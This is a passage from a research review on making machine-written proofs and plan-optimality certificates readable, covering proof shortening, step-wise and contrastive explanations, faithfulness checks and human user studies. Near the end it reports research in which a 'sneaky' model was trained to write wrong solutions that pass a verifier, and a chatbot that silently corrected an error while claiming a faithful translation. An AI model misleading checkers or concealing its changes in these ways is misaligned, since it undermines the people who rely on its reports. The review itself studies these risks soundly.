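Unlike deleting steps, adding a good lemma reorganises a proof's argument. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, a proof that the overlap of two sets *s* and *t* is the same as the overlap of *t* and *s*. The proof shows that anything in both *s* and *t* is in both *t* and *s*, then repeats the argument with the letters swapped. The paper's system, built from language models, turns each half into a separate statement, then looks for general lemmas that cover similar statements. Here, one lemma about any two sets would cover both halves.

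They compared it with a coding agent that had standard instructions for reorganising proofs. On 96 proofs of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, their system scored 4.18 for readability and the agent scored 3.67. On 12 other proofs, their system scored 4.26 and the agent 3.99, although their system cut only 4.5% of the words and the agent cut 8.3%. This suggests that organisation matters more to a reader than length, but the evidence is weak because a language model gave the scores. In a check on 28 problems, the model picked the same version as the human review 75% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

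An abstraction shortens a proof by treating many states as one. In the task with 20 light switches, recording only how many lights are off reduces more than a million states to 21. A lower bound for the simplified task also holds for the real one, because every real plan works in the simplified task at the same cost.

The simplified task may also allow plans that the real one doesn't, and then the bound can be too low. LeanPlan's formula, for example, leaves out who is going where, so its bound is too low when two passengers want to swap floors. A planner that produces readable proofs would have to find an abstraction with few enough cases for a person to check and enough detail for an exact bound, and for some tasks no such abstraction will exist.

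### Models that learn to shorten proofs

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) attributes the length of machine proofs to training that rewards only correctness. One machine-written Lean proof of a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem had 4,357 lines, 16 times the length of the informal version.

Researchers trained a fairly small language model to get better at shortening proofs. In each round of training, the model proposes four shorter versions of a proof, and the proof checker Lean rejects the invalid ones. The model then learns from the shortest valid version if it is at least 20% shorter than the original. To shorten a new proof, the model writes 64 versions, keeps the shortest valid one and repeats the process on that version.

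After eight rounds, the last two with 1,024 versions each, the average proof length had fallen from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on the harder PutnamBench. The average reduction per proof was 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench, and one Putnam proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. Four olympiad proofs shrank by about half, but the longest still had 20,506 tokens, which is far too long for most readers.

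Later systems have aimed to do more than shorten proofs. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained models to use fewer commands, divide a proof into more independent parts, or name fewer outside lemmas. Dividing a proof often makes it longer. *ImProver 2* describes all three measures as proxies that don't establish what human maintainers prefer.

Training a language model to shorten proofs doesn't always help much. Bourigault found that on miniF2F, running the trimming program repeatedly shortened proofs more than any tested combination of the program and a language model. On 19 PutnamBench proofs, training a model to rewrite whole proofs increased its reduction in length from 2.8% to 5.5%. Gu and colleagues reported a much larger reduction, but with different proofs and methods.

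### When a shorter proof explains less

A proof can also score better on these measures by leaving out its reasons. A powerful automated command counts as one command, however much work it does, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that such a command can rely on many lemmas that the proof doesn't name.

*Lean Refactor* (2026) gives the example of a competition problem about four whole numbers whose product is 40,320. The numbers satisfy *ab* + *a* + *b* = 524, *bc* + *b* + *c* = 146 and *cd* + *c* + *d* = 104, and the task is to show that *a* − *d* = 10. A short Lean proof tries values of *b* up to 525 and leaves hundreds of cases to automation. Another proof has more than 130 lines of explicit arithmetic, but Lean compiles it over 20 times faster.

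Most people would probably prefer a different argument. Adding 1 to both sides of each equation gives

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) = 525, (*b* + 1)(*c* + 1) = 147 and (*c* + 1)(*d* + 1) = 105.

So *b* + 1 divides both 525 and 147, and *c* + 1 divides both 147 and 105, which means both divide 21. Their product is 147, so one is 7 and the other is 21. If *b* + 1 were 7, *a* would be 74, which doesn't divide 40,320. So *b* + 1 is 21, which gives *a* = 24 and *d* = 14. This proof is also short, but a reader can see where the 10 comes from.

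The lift task could have an even more cryptic proof. Someone could state the bound as a claim about the 45 sequences of one to three actions and prove it with the single Lean command `decide`, which has Lean work through the cases. This one-word proof wouldn't show why three actions aren't enough.

Measuring the computer's work as well as the length of the text would reveal proofs that are short because they leave more work to the computer. Gu and colleagues found that most of their shortened proofs ran faster, but some ran much slower because the model had replaced a quick method with brute force. When they minimised Lean's computing effort instead of the number of tokens, the slow proofs disappeared and the text was only slightly longer.

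The order of the steps matters too. In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) imagine a lecturer who keeps each result on the blackboard until its last use. They measure an audience's effort by adding up the number of results on the board at every step. In a proof that there is no largest prime, written for the proof assistant Metamath, the result of the first step isn't needed until step 48. Reordering the steps cut the total from 224 to 137, and the most results on the board at once from 9 to 6, without changing the proof's length. Among the 17,910 proofs in the Metamath library that use some result more than once, reordering cut the total by about a quarter on average. They didn't test whether readers found the new order easier.

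Even a short, well-ordered formal proof may not follow the clearest line of thought. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), a mathematics paper based on machine-written Lean proofs, explains that such files spell out routine bookkeeping and tend to take the route that the library's lemmas make easiest. Its authors had to reconstruct the ideas before writing them up.

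### When understanding makes a proof shorter

The best evidence that short proofs and understanding go together comes from research on neural networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They used 102 strategies to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the amount of computation in it.

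The simplest strategy is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The shorter proofs depend on knowing how the network works. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most attention. If it is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, its structure guarantees that it is also right on related inputs with four, so a proof can skip those.

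| Strategy | Knowledge of the network | Operations, roughly | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | How its parts fit together | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best of the shortest proofs | What each part does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs left less of the network's behaviour unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the simplified description was closer to the real network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of explanations, because only a simple and accurate explanation can yield a short proof of a tight bound.

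The networks were tiny, however, and Gross and colleagues say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. They had already worked out how the networks functioned and used that knowledge to shorten the proofs. A short proof of this kind is good evidence that its author understood how the network functions, but readers still have to learn that themselves.

Small errors were another obstacle. When nobody understood how the errors in different parts of a network combined, the proof had to allow for the worst case, and some of the short proofs could guarantee only an accuracy close to zero.

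Optimality proofs leave less room for such losses. A guarantee of at least 70% accuracy is still useful when the true accuracy is 99.9%, but a lower bound of 6 on plan cost doesn't prove that a plan of cost 7 is optimal.

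## Whether explanations taken from a proof are faithful to it

When a proof is too long to read, a person could read an explanation of it instead. An explanation is shorter because it leaves things out, but it can be wrong even when the proof is right. An explanation is faithful to the task if its statements are true and together establish the bound, which is enough for someone who only wants to rely on the bound. It is faithful to the proof if it also follows the proof's reasoning, which matters to someone who wants to know what is in a particular certificate, for example to find a bug in the planner.

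### One fact at a time

*A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns, 2020) presents a way to explain logic puzzles step by step. Each step combines a few of the puzzle's rules with facts from earlier steps to derive a new fact, such as who ordered what in the paper's main example, a puzzle about people ordering pasta. The same fact can have several correct explanations. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) shows two for one Sudoku cell, which rely on different rules and different filled-in cells.

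Researchers later used such steps to explain why a problem has no solution and why a solution is optimal. For optimality, they can require a better solution and derive a contradiction step by step. In the lift task, the explanation would start by assuming that three actions are enough. The lift may skip a turn, so this assumption also covers shorter plans.

| Step | Reasons | New fact |
|---|---|---|
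| 1 | The lift starts at floor 1, and the passenger can board only at floor 2 | After the first action, the passenger is still waiting |
| 2 | Fact 1; the passenger must have arrived after the third action; boarding and leaving are separate actions | After the second action, the passenger is aboard |
| 3 | Facts 1 and 2; boarding happens at floor 2 | After the second action, the lift is at floor 2 |
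| 4 | Fact 2; the passenger must leave with the third action, which is possible only at floor 3 | After the second action, the lift is at floor 3 |

Facts 3 and 4 contradict each other, so every plan costs at least 4. Floor 4 doesn't appear in the explanation, which would be the same if there were 200 floors. But each fact is about one moment in the plan, so an explanation for a plan of 100 actions could need hundreds of facts.

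### From a solver's proof to a list of steps

Finding such steps from scratch is slow, because a program has to solve many hard problems to find even one good step. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, start from a proof that the solver has already written. A solver's proof differs from an explanation in two ways. It uses low-level constraints that modelling software has generated from the user's own, and many of its conclusions are about several variables at once, such as "the lift is at floor 2 or the passenger is waiting". Their program converts the proof in five stages:

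1. It removes every step whose conclusion involves an auxiliary variable, which the modelling software added and the user has never seen. Any later step that used the conclusion gets the removed step's reasons instead.
2. It replaces each low-level constraint with the user's constraint that it came from.
3. It deletes steps that nothing later depends on.
4. It removes steps whose conclusions are about more than one variable, again passing their reasons on.
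5. It merges steps that have the same reasons.

The program can also look for unnecessary reasons. It works backwards from the contradiction and, for each fact it still needs, assumes that the fact is false. It then searches for a minimal set of reasons that conflicts with that assumption, meaning that dropping any one reason would remove the conflict. The "local" version considers only the reasons in the solver's step. The "global" version can choose from all the user's constraints and all earlier facts.

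Every step in the explanation follows from its reasons, and every reason is either one of the user's constraints or an earlier fact. The explanation is therefore a proof too, and another program can check it step by step without trusting the conversion. The global version can replace the solver's reasons with completely different ones, so the explanation may differ from the solver's proof, but it still shows why the bound holds.

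Bleukx and colleagues tested the method on 100 unsolvable Sudokus, among other problems. With deletion alone, explanations had 86 steps on average, and the hardest step combined 7.5 constraints. Global minimisation reduced these averages to 63 steps and 3.4 constraints. The best earlier method found simpler explanations, with 37 steps and 1.2 constraints, but even the slowest version of the new method was at least ten times faster. They also tested 100 factory scheduling problems with deadlines too tight to meet. Proving that no schedule can meet a deadline is close to proving a schedule optimal. The minimised explanations for these problems had about two steps, each using a single constraint. But one constraint can cover many variables, so even a step that uses only one can be hard to follow.

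If the program removes every step of the solver's proof, it returns a single step in which constraints from the problem contradict one another, which is valid but explains nothing. Bleukx and colleagues consider this outcome unlikely for their problems. It seems much more likely for the pseudo-Boolean certificates of Dold and colleagues, because the whole invariant consists of auxiliary variables that stand for conditions on the state and the cost, and removing them would remove the argument. Some of these variables could be worth keeping if they had readable names, such as "the passenger is waiting and the lift is elsewhere". Bleukx and colleagues also think extra variables could shorten explanations, but they leave open how to present these variables to users.

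### "Why not go straight to floor 3?"

People who doubt a plan often have an alternative in mind. Fox, Long and Magazzeni drew attention to users' "why" questions in 2017, and *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for answering them. The user asks "why A rather than B?", and the system turns B into a restriction on the task. A planner solves the restricted task, and the user compares the new plan with the old one. The user can then ask about the new plan, and repeated questions can form what *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes as a tree of explanations.

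To force an action into the plan, the system adds a new variable that only this action makes true and includes it in the goal. Suppose someone asks why the lift doesn't go straight to floor 3, and the system responds by requiring the move from floor 1 to floor 3. The shortest plan now takes five actions, and there are two plans of that length. In one, the lift goes to floor 3, back to floor 2 for the passenger, and to floor 3 again. In the other, it fetches the passenger from floor 2, returns to floor 1 and then goes to floor 3. The second plan satisfies the restriction but doesn't answer the question, which was about the lift's first move. The system can avoid this by treating the question as "why is this action used here, rather than that one?", a separate type in Krarup and colleagues' list, and applying it to the initial state. Only the first plan then remains, and the answer is that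 going straight to floor 3 takes one more action.

Their warehouse example has the same difficulty. Two robots deliver pallets in about 20 time units, and a user asks why one robot doesn't set up shelf 4. The planner returns a 23-unit plan in which that robot sets up the shelf but neither robot uses it. Under a stricter restriction, where setting up the shelf must contribute to the goal, the planner returns a 29-unit plan in which the robot puts a pallet on shelf 4 and picks it up again. This satisfies the restriction but probably isn't what the user had in mind.

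Krarup and colleagues validate each new plan against the original task, so the user can be sure that it works, but they don't guarantee that it is the lowest-cost plan satisfying the restriction, because the planner need not be optimal. If it returned a plan of cost 6 that also stopped at floor 4, the user would think that going straight to floor 3 wasted two actions instead of one. An optimality certificate for the restricted task would show whether the new plan is optimal.

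The proof for the original plan can sometimes answer the question without a new search. After the lift has gone to floor 3, the passenger is still waiting and the lift isn't at floor 2. In the hand-made table of lower bounds, every such state needs at least 4 more actions, which makes 5 in total. The blind-search certificate gives the same state a lower bound of 3, which makes 4 in total. This rules out the alternative being better than the original plan, but not its being equally good. A certificate only has to show that no other plan is better, so it may not show that a particular alternative is worse.

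A contrastive answer also covers only one alternative. In the lift task, a plan can depart from the original in ten ways: two other first moves, three moves instead of boarding, two other moves with the passenger aboard, and three moves instead of leaving. If a checker confirmed for each of the ten that no plan departing in that way costs less than 4, the answers together would prove the original plan optimal. With 200 floors, the proof would need 794 such answers. A user who asks three or four questions gets a useful impression of the alternatives but does not get a proof.

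A user could also ask why the planner didn't choose a plan that costs 3, which is the kind of question optimality is about. No such plan exists, so there is nothing to compare. Krarup and colleagues don't try to explain such cases, and the user would learn only that the planner had failed.

### Conflicts between goals

When a budget is too small for everything the user wants, a system can list which goals conflict. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) uses a framework by Eifler and colleagues that searches for minimal unsolvable goal subsets. These are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable.

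Suppose Ana and Ben are waiting at floor 2 and Cleo at floor 4. All three want to go to floor 3, and the budget is 6. Delivering Ana and Ben costs 6. Delivering Cleo with either of them costs 7, because the lift has to make a third move. The two minimal conflicts are therefore {Ana, Cleo} and {Ben, Cleo}.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), in which a language model discusses such conflicts with the user, also defines minimal correction sets. A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the user could give up to make the rest achievable, where giving up only some of them wouldn't be enough. It has to include at least one goal from every conflict. Here the user can give up Cleo, or both Ana and Ben.

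A checker can confirm all of this. Each conflict needs a certificate that delivering both passengers costs at least 7. A plan that delivers Ana and Ben at cost 6 and a plan that delivers Cleo at cost 4 then show that there are no other minimal conflicts, because any group without a conflict can be delivered by one of these plans.

A list of conflicts can be correct without showing the simple reason behind them. If ten passengers all want to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and the budget is 12, the lift can deliver any five of them but not six. The list then has 210 conflicts, one for each group of six. A person could explain them all by saying that delivering a group takes two moves plus two actions for each passenger. The method also adds nothing for the original lift task, which has only one goal, because with a budget of 3 the only conflict is that the passenger can't arrive.

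### Explaining the limit in a simpler task

*Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) explains why a task has no plan by looking for a simpler task that has none either. In one example, a user asks for a single taxi for four people and learns that this is impossible. The system should be able to reply that new city rules no longer let a taxi carry three passengers, which it would have to do before it could carry four.

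The method first removes state variables from the task, along with every precondition and effect that mentions them, and looks for a very simple version that still has no plan. It then takes a slightly simpler version that does have plans and extracts subgoals that every plan for that version must achieve (landmarks). Finally, it tests these subgoals in order in the version without a plan and reports the first that cannot be achieved. It tests each subgoal by making it the goal of a new task and running a planner.

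Removing variables from a task never removes a plan, so a certificate that the simpler task is unsolvable proves that the full task is unsolvable too. Likewise, a subgoal that can't be achieved in the simpler task can't be achieved in the full one. But the explanation can still be wrong about the earlier subgoals, because they may be achievable only in the simpler task. For example, if the simpler task ignores the lift's jammed doors, the system could report that the passenger can board but not arrive, when the passenger can't even board.

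Sreedharan and colleagues left for future work explanations of why every plan is too expensive. Their method could be tried on the lift using the capped task of Mugdan and colleagues, in which no plan may cost more than 3. The simplified versions of this task have to keep the variables for the cost so far. They can drop the variables that record whether the lift is at floor 1 or floor 4, because the same four actions are still necessary. If they also drop the variable for floor 2, the passenger can board straight away and three actions are enough.

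The user therefore learns that only floors 2 and 3 matter, which is useful. The subgoals are less helpful. In the version that ignores floor 2, every plan has to get the passenger aboard and the lift to floor 3. When floor 2 is restored, three actions are still enough to achieve both subgoals. They are not enough to achieve the goal itself, the passenger's arrival, but the user already knew that.

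### Presenting a proof and explaining it

All of these methods produce formal objects, such as sets of constraints, plans or smaller tasks, but most people would rather read ordinary sentences. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (Farmer, 2026) distinguishes two ways of providing them. A program can translate a formal proof into natural language relatively easily, but the result still serves to certify the theorem. People need "autoexplanation", which turns such a proof into one that communicates its ideas. Farmer expects this to be much harder because the program would have to understand both the mathematical context and the audience.

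A direct translation of the blind-search certificate for the lift task would begin, "If the passenger is waiting and the lift is at floor 1, the cost so far is at least 0. If the passenger is waiting and the lift is at floor 2, the cost so far is at least 1." Six more entries and the arguments for all the actions would follow. Every sentence would be correct, but a reader would still not see that the lift has to visit floor 2 and then floor 3.

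Direct translation can at least be made reliable. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, describes Informath, which uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It converts a statement from Lean or another proof assistant into a common formal language, then uses a grammar to produce text in English, French, German or Swedish. In one output, where *a* and *c* are odd integers, the conclusion reads "*ab* + *bc* is even for all integers *b*." The same rules always apply, so someone can examine them once and then rely on them, as with a checker. The drawback is style. Ranta notes that the output of earlier systems of this kind becomes hard to read as proofs grow more complex, and calls fluency a genuine research problem.

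Language models write more fluent explanations, and turning a formal proof into prose is easier for them than translating prose into Lean. According to *AIProver* (2026), this is because a formal proof states every assumption and names every fact it uses, so the model only has to express what is already there. Its errors are mostly omissions or paraphrases that drift from the original meaning.

A short explanation can leave out some details without misleading anyone. One is that the lift formula, which normally excludes the lift's current floor, excludes no floor if a state has no recorded position for the lift. Pereira and colleagues mention this only in an appendix. Leaving out the task checks would be much worse, because readers would then think the formula worked for passengers with two destinations.

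Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, combined the two approaches. Their system chooses a sentence template for each Lean command and has a language model fill in the gaps. The model then summarises the sentences into a single text, starting with the innermost parts of the proof. One author graded 1,242 translated steps from 38 proofs, counting vagueness and unnecessary detail as faults. More than 80% of steps had no faults with templates, compared with only about 50% without them, but templates also increased the number of steps with outright errors. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is small by today's standards, so current models would probably do better. Still, if 80% of steps have no faults and faults are independent, only about one in nine ten-step explanations would have none.

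A wrong explanation is especially hard to notice when the bound is true. For the two passengers who want to swap floors 2 and 3, the minimum cost is 7. A model might generate an explanation that the lift needs two boardings, two departures, a move to each of the two floors and a return to floor 1. The total matches the certificate, but the lift doesn't have to return to floor 1. It needs a seventh action because it must visit one of the two floors twice. A reader who believed the wrong explanation would expect the minimum cost for a single passenger to be 5 instead of 4.

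### Checking the prose sentence by sentence

Lean can approve a proof without checking that the explanation beside it describes that proof, because it treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Euclid, who proved that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. He assumed that one side was longer, cut it down to the length of the other, and derived that a smaller triangle would equal the larger one containing it, which is impossible. A valid Lean proof can instead lay a mirror image of the triangle over the original, which uses none of Euclid's steps.

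They set five conditions for a formal proof that follows a written one:

- **Coverage:** the written proof is divided into pieces, with nothing left out.
- **Atomicity:** each piece makes one claim, with any assumptions marked separately.
- **Atomic faithfulness:** the formal version of each claim and assumption means the same as the written one.
- **Order:** the claims come in the same order in both proofs.
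- **Citation:** when a piece cites an earlier theorem, the formal proof uses that theorem before it reaches the claim.

A simple program can check coverage, order and citation. The other two conditions depend on meaning, so a person or a language model has to judge them. Mao and colleagues stress that the five conditions are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also think complete faithfulness is impossible, since written proofs skip steps that a formal proof has to include.

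The system Pistis turns each written claim into a formal one and then tries to prove the claims in order. If it can't prove one, it may try to prove the opposite or find a counterexample. In the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, it helped find 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the translation. In one, the text cites the theorem about halving an angle where it should cite the one about halving a line. Pistis also refuted a machine-written proof that wrongly called an angle a right angle.

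Pistis works only for Euclidean geometry, but the same idea could test an explanation of a planning proof. In the explanation of the swap, "the lift must return to floor 1" would become a formal claim about all plans. That claim is false, because one optimal plan takes the first passenger from floor 2 to floor 3, takes the second back to floor 2, and never returns to floor 1. The checker would have to test that exact sentence because, as *FaithSieve* (2026) points out, a formal result supports a written step only if it is about the same step and expresses it correctly. A proof that every plan costs at least 7 is therefore no evidence for the sentence about floor 1.

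Such a test can also be too forgiving. *LeanSide* (2026) lists several ways researchers have measured faithfulness, including whether a system avoids silently repairing mistakes. In Bastounis and colleagues' example, a chatbot corrected a wrong factorisation without saying so while translating it into Lean. A system that did the same with the lift explanation might replace "must return to floor 1" with "must visit one floor twice" and report that everything was correct, while the user still read the uncorrected sentence.

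The corrected sentence would pass the test because, together with the two boardings and two departures, it gives a complete argument for the bound of 7, which a checker can accept without the planner's certificate. The user could then rely on the explanation even if the planner had found the bound by searching every state.

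## What tests with human readers show

An explanation can be entirely faithful and still not help its reader. Only tests with people can settle whether it helps. These tests measure three outcomes that researchers often fail to separate. Satisfaction means readers find an explanation clear or say they trust it. Correct prediction means they can work out new cases. For example, someone who has read why the lift task needs four actions should be able to say that three are enough if the passenger waits at floor 1. Error detection means readers notice mistakes, such as a move missing from the task file.

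No published study seems to have tested people on proofs that a plan is optimal. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with logic programs, games, software and specifications for robots.

### Liking an explanation

Research on explaining plans has mostly looked at what people ask for and like. Krarup and colleagues studied the questions that users asked about plans in three small domains, and the vast majority took the form "why A rather than B?". In the user study for *RADAR-X* (2020), a planning assistant, 32 of 35 people asked for an explanation. They could ask why the system had suggested its plan over all others, which is the question an optimality proof answers, or why it hadn't suggested the plan they had chosen. Both studies show that people want explanations, but neither shows that the explanations helped them. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* describes its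 user study, on conflicts between goals, as preliminary.

In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), people read seven explanations for each of a robot's routes, rated how well they understood the information and how much they trusted it, and chose the explanations they preferred. A false explanation could score well on all three measures. For example, the wrong account of why two passengers who swap floors need seven actions is short and plausible, and it adds up to the right number.

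Popular tools don't always improve comprehension. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system of annotated videos that linked each statement in a proof to the ones it depended on. Students liked the videos, but their comprehension didn't measurably improve.

Judges' opinions of how well they find errors need the same caution. The judges who marked machine-written proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) began to receive automatic summaries after the first few hundred proofs, and said the summaries made them faster and more accurate at finding errors. The researchers compared how often the judges agreed with the summarising model before and after the change. This comparison can reveal bias, but not whether the judges found more errors.

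### Predicting new cases

The clearest success is an experiment by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, reported in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They modelled their test on school reading comprehension, with people studying a set of rules and then answering questions about particular cases. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew the programming language Prolog. The material was an invented chemistry whose hidden rule had the same structure as the relation "grandparent".

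Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rule from labelled examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. After they read rules that a machine-learning program had found, their average rose to 5.24. A different 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33. That is more than one standard deviation above the group that had only the examples, so practice alone can't explain the improvement.

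But these students only had to apply a rule. In the same way, someone could use LeanPlan's formula to calculate a lower bound for any building without knowing why the formula never overestimates.

In another experiment, with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues tested something close to adding a lemma to a proof. A program that defines "great-grandparent" needs eight rules if it uses only "mother" and "father", but three if it first defines "parent". The extra definition seemed to help only in the hardest version, where all names were meaningless and nobody had prompted the students to think about what the program meant. The gain was about 1.6 points out of 7 and could be chance (p = 0.09). Familiar names helped more reliably. Students who could say what a program defined also scored higher (5.75 against 3.08 for "ancestor"). A certificate with variables called "passenger waiting" may therefore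 be easier to follow than one with numbered variables, even if both are the same length.

Explanations can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources. People recruited online had to find the best move in positions they could win in one, two or three moves. The main analysis covered 58 people whose initial scores were middling. During training, half of them saw only the correct moves, and the other half also got explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

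| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One | No clear difference |
| Two | Better than learning without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The rule for winning in two moves is to make two threats at once and leave the opponent with none. The three-move rule is longer, with seven clauses, and few participants could describe more than two of the ideas in it. Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if people can take it in and if using it is easier than solving the problem directly. For a one-move win, looking at the board is just as easy as using the rule.

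The evidence for harm isn't strong. The main analysis left out 32 of the 90 people recruited online, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Still, it is a reason not to assume that explanations are harmless. The five-line invariant for the lift is probably short enough to help readers, but LeanPlan's Satellite heuristic has seven interacting terms and may well be too long to help.

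Breaking an argument into stages may help readers understand it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. The hand-made table for the lift task already proves its bounds in stages, first 1, then 2, then 3, then 4.

Explanations written by language models haven't yet been shown to teach people well in this kind of test. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. They then checked whether people could use the same strategy for blocked water pipes and for searching a sorted list. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 received no explanation, 62 received explanations written by language models and 42 received short ones written by experts. Scores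 didn't differ significantly between the groups in any of the three settings.

A further analysis looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. On the circuits, those given expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those given none, while the language models' explanations gave no advantage. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated. Today's models may also explain better than DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the explanations here. Language models acting as judges had preferred these explanations to the templates that helped people in earlier studies. This mismatch between what the judges preferred and what helped people is a good reason to doubt readability scores from a model, including those for reorganised Lean proofs.

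Readers may get more from a proof they can experiment with. Kambhamettu and colleagues generated a Lean proof that followed a written one step by step and linked the two. One of their theorems states that *x*² − 1 is not prime for any whole number *x* greater than 2. A reader can move a slider to *x* = 2, where the expression equals 3, and see which step of the proof fails. In a study with 16 people, those who used this tool gave more correct and more detailed answers about proofs than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred the tool users' descriptions of the proofs. The study is small, but the tool's approach would suit planning, where a user could move the passenger to floor 1 and see which line of the argument no longer applies.

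### Finding errors

The study closest to auditing a proof of optimality tested whether people could check specifications for a robot team. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a formal specification of the plans that one team could follow. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, which, like optimality, is a claim about all possible plans. If they answered no, they had to say whether no plan could meet the specification or some plan that met it would lose.

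Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They did much better on valid specifications than on faulty ones. When a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, by a little over one standard deviation. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone auditing an optimality claim could make the same mistake by confirming that the plan works without considering the alternatives.

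The specifications were presented as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and none included a test of that claim on anyone but its own authors.

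A different structure might help readers more than a translation into English. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 25 people read specifications for a block-sorting robot faster and more accurately when these had several levels instead of one long formula. But the researchers excluded people who did badly on the objective questions, so the result may not hold for readers who find the logic difficult.

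Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar bias towards acceptance in software. They gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a formal assertion about its output that a language model had written. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who did better.

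In the most extreme example, a function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required the result [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion recognised that it was wrong.

At these rates, one person's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is right. If one assertion in ten is wrong, an assertion that a programmer accepts has a 93% chance of being right, up from 90% before the check. More careful reading may do better, since the programmers spent only about two minutes on each question. Those who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted a wrong one took 97.

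English comments beside the assertions didn't improve accuracy, even when the comments were exact. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers did significantly worse than with an exact comment. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments (4.25 out of 5) than with no comment (3.99). This matters for explanations of proofs because omissions are among the most common errors language models make when they turn formal proofs into prose.

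Explanations raise trust in wrong answers outside programming too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. They relied more on the model's answers when these came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself. Linking each sentence in an explanation of an optimality proof to the formal claim behind it might have a similar effect to linking to sources, but nobody has tested this.

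People can also make errors in statements they write themselves. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) followed people who translated problems and proofs into a formal language with or without AI tools. A few got the statement wrong and then proved their wrong version correctly. Each group had only three or four people per problem, so the study is too small to show how common this is.

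It may be better to let machines look for errors and have people confirm them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI verifier called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions still held. Kaufman and colleagues' interviews with ten more programmers also support this approach. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer judged an assertion wrong, they worked through a concrete counterexample, usually to confirm an existing suspicion. A machine could supply such examples. For the lift, the question might be, "The file doesn't allow a move from floor 2 to floor 3. Is that right?"

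### Training models to write for a checker

Another approach is to train models to write solutions that people can check more easily. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tested this on grade-school mathematics. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to judge. The researchers therefore trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that a smaller verifier model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful model's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky model's. The same training can therefore produce both text that helps readers and text that misleads them. A formal checker protects readers of an optimality certificate from a false bound, but not from a misleading explanation of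 a true one.

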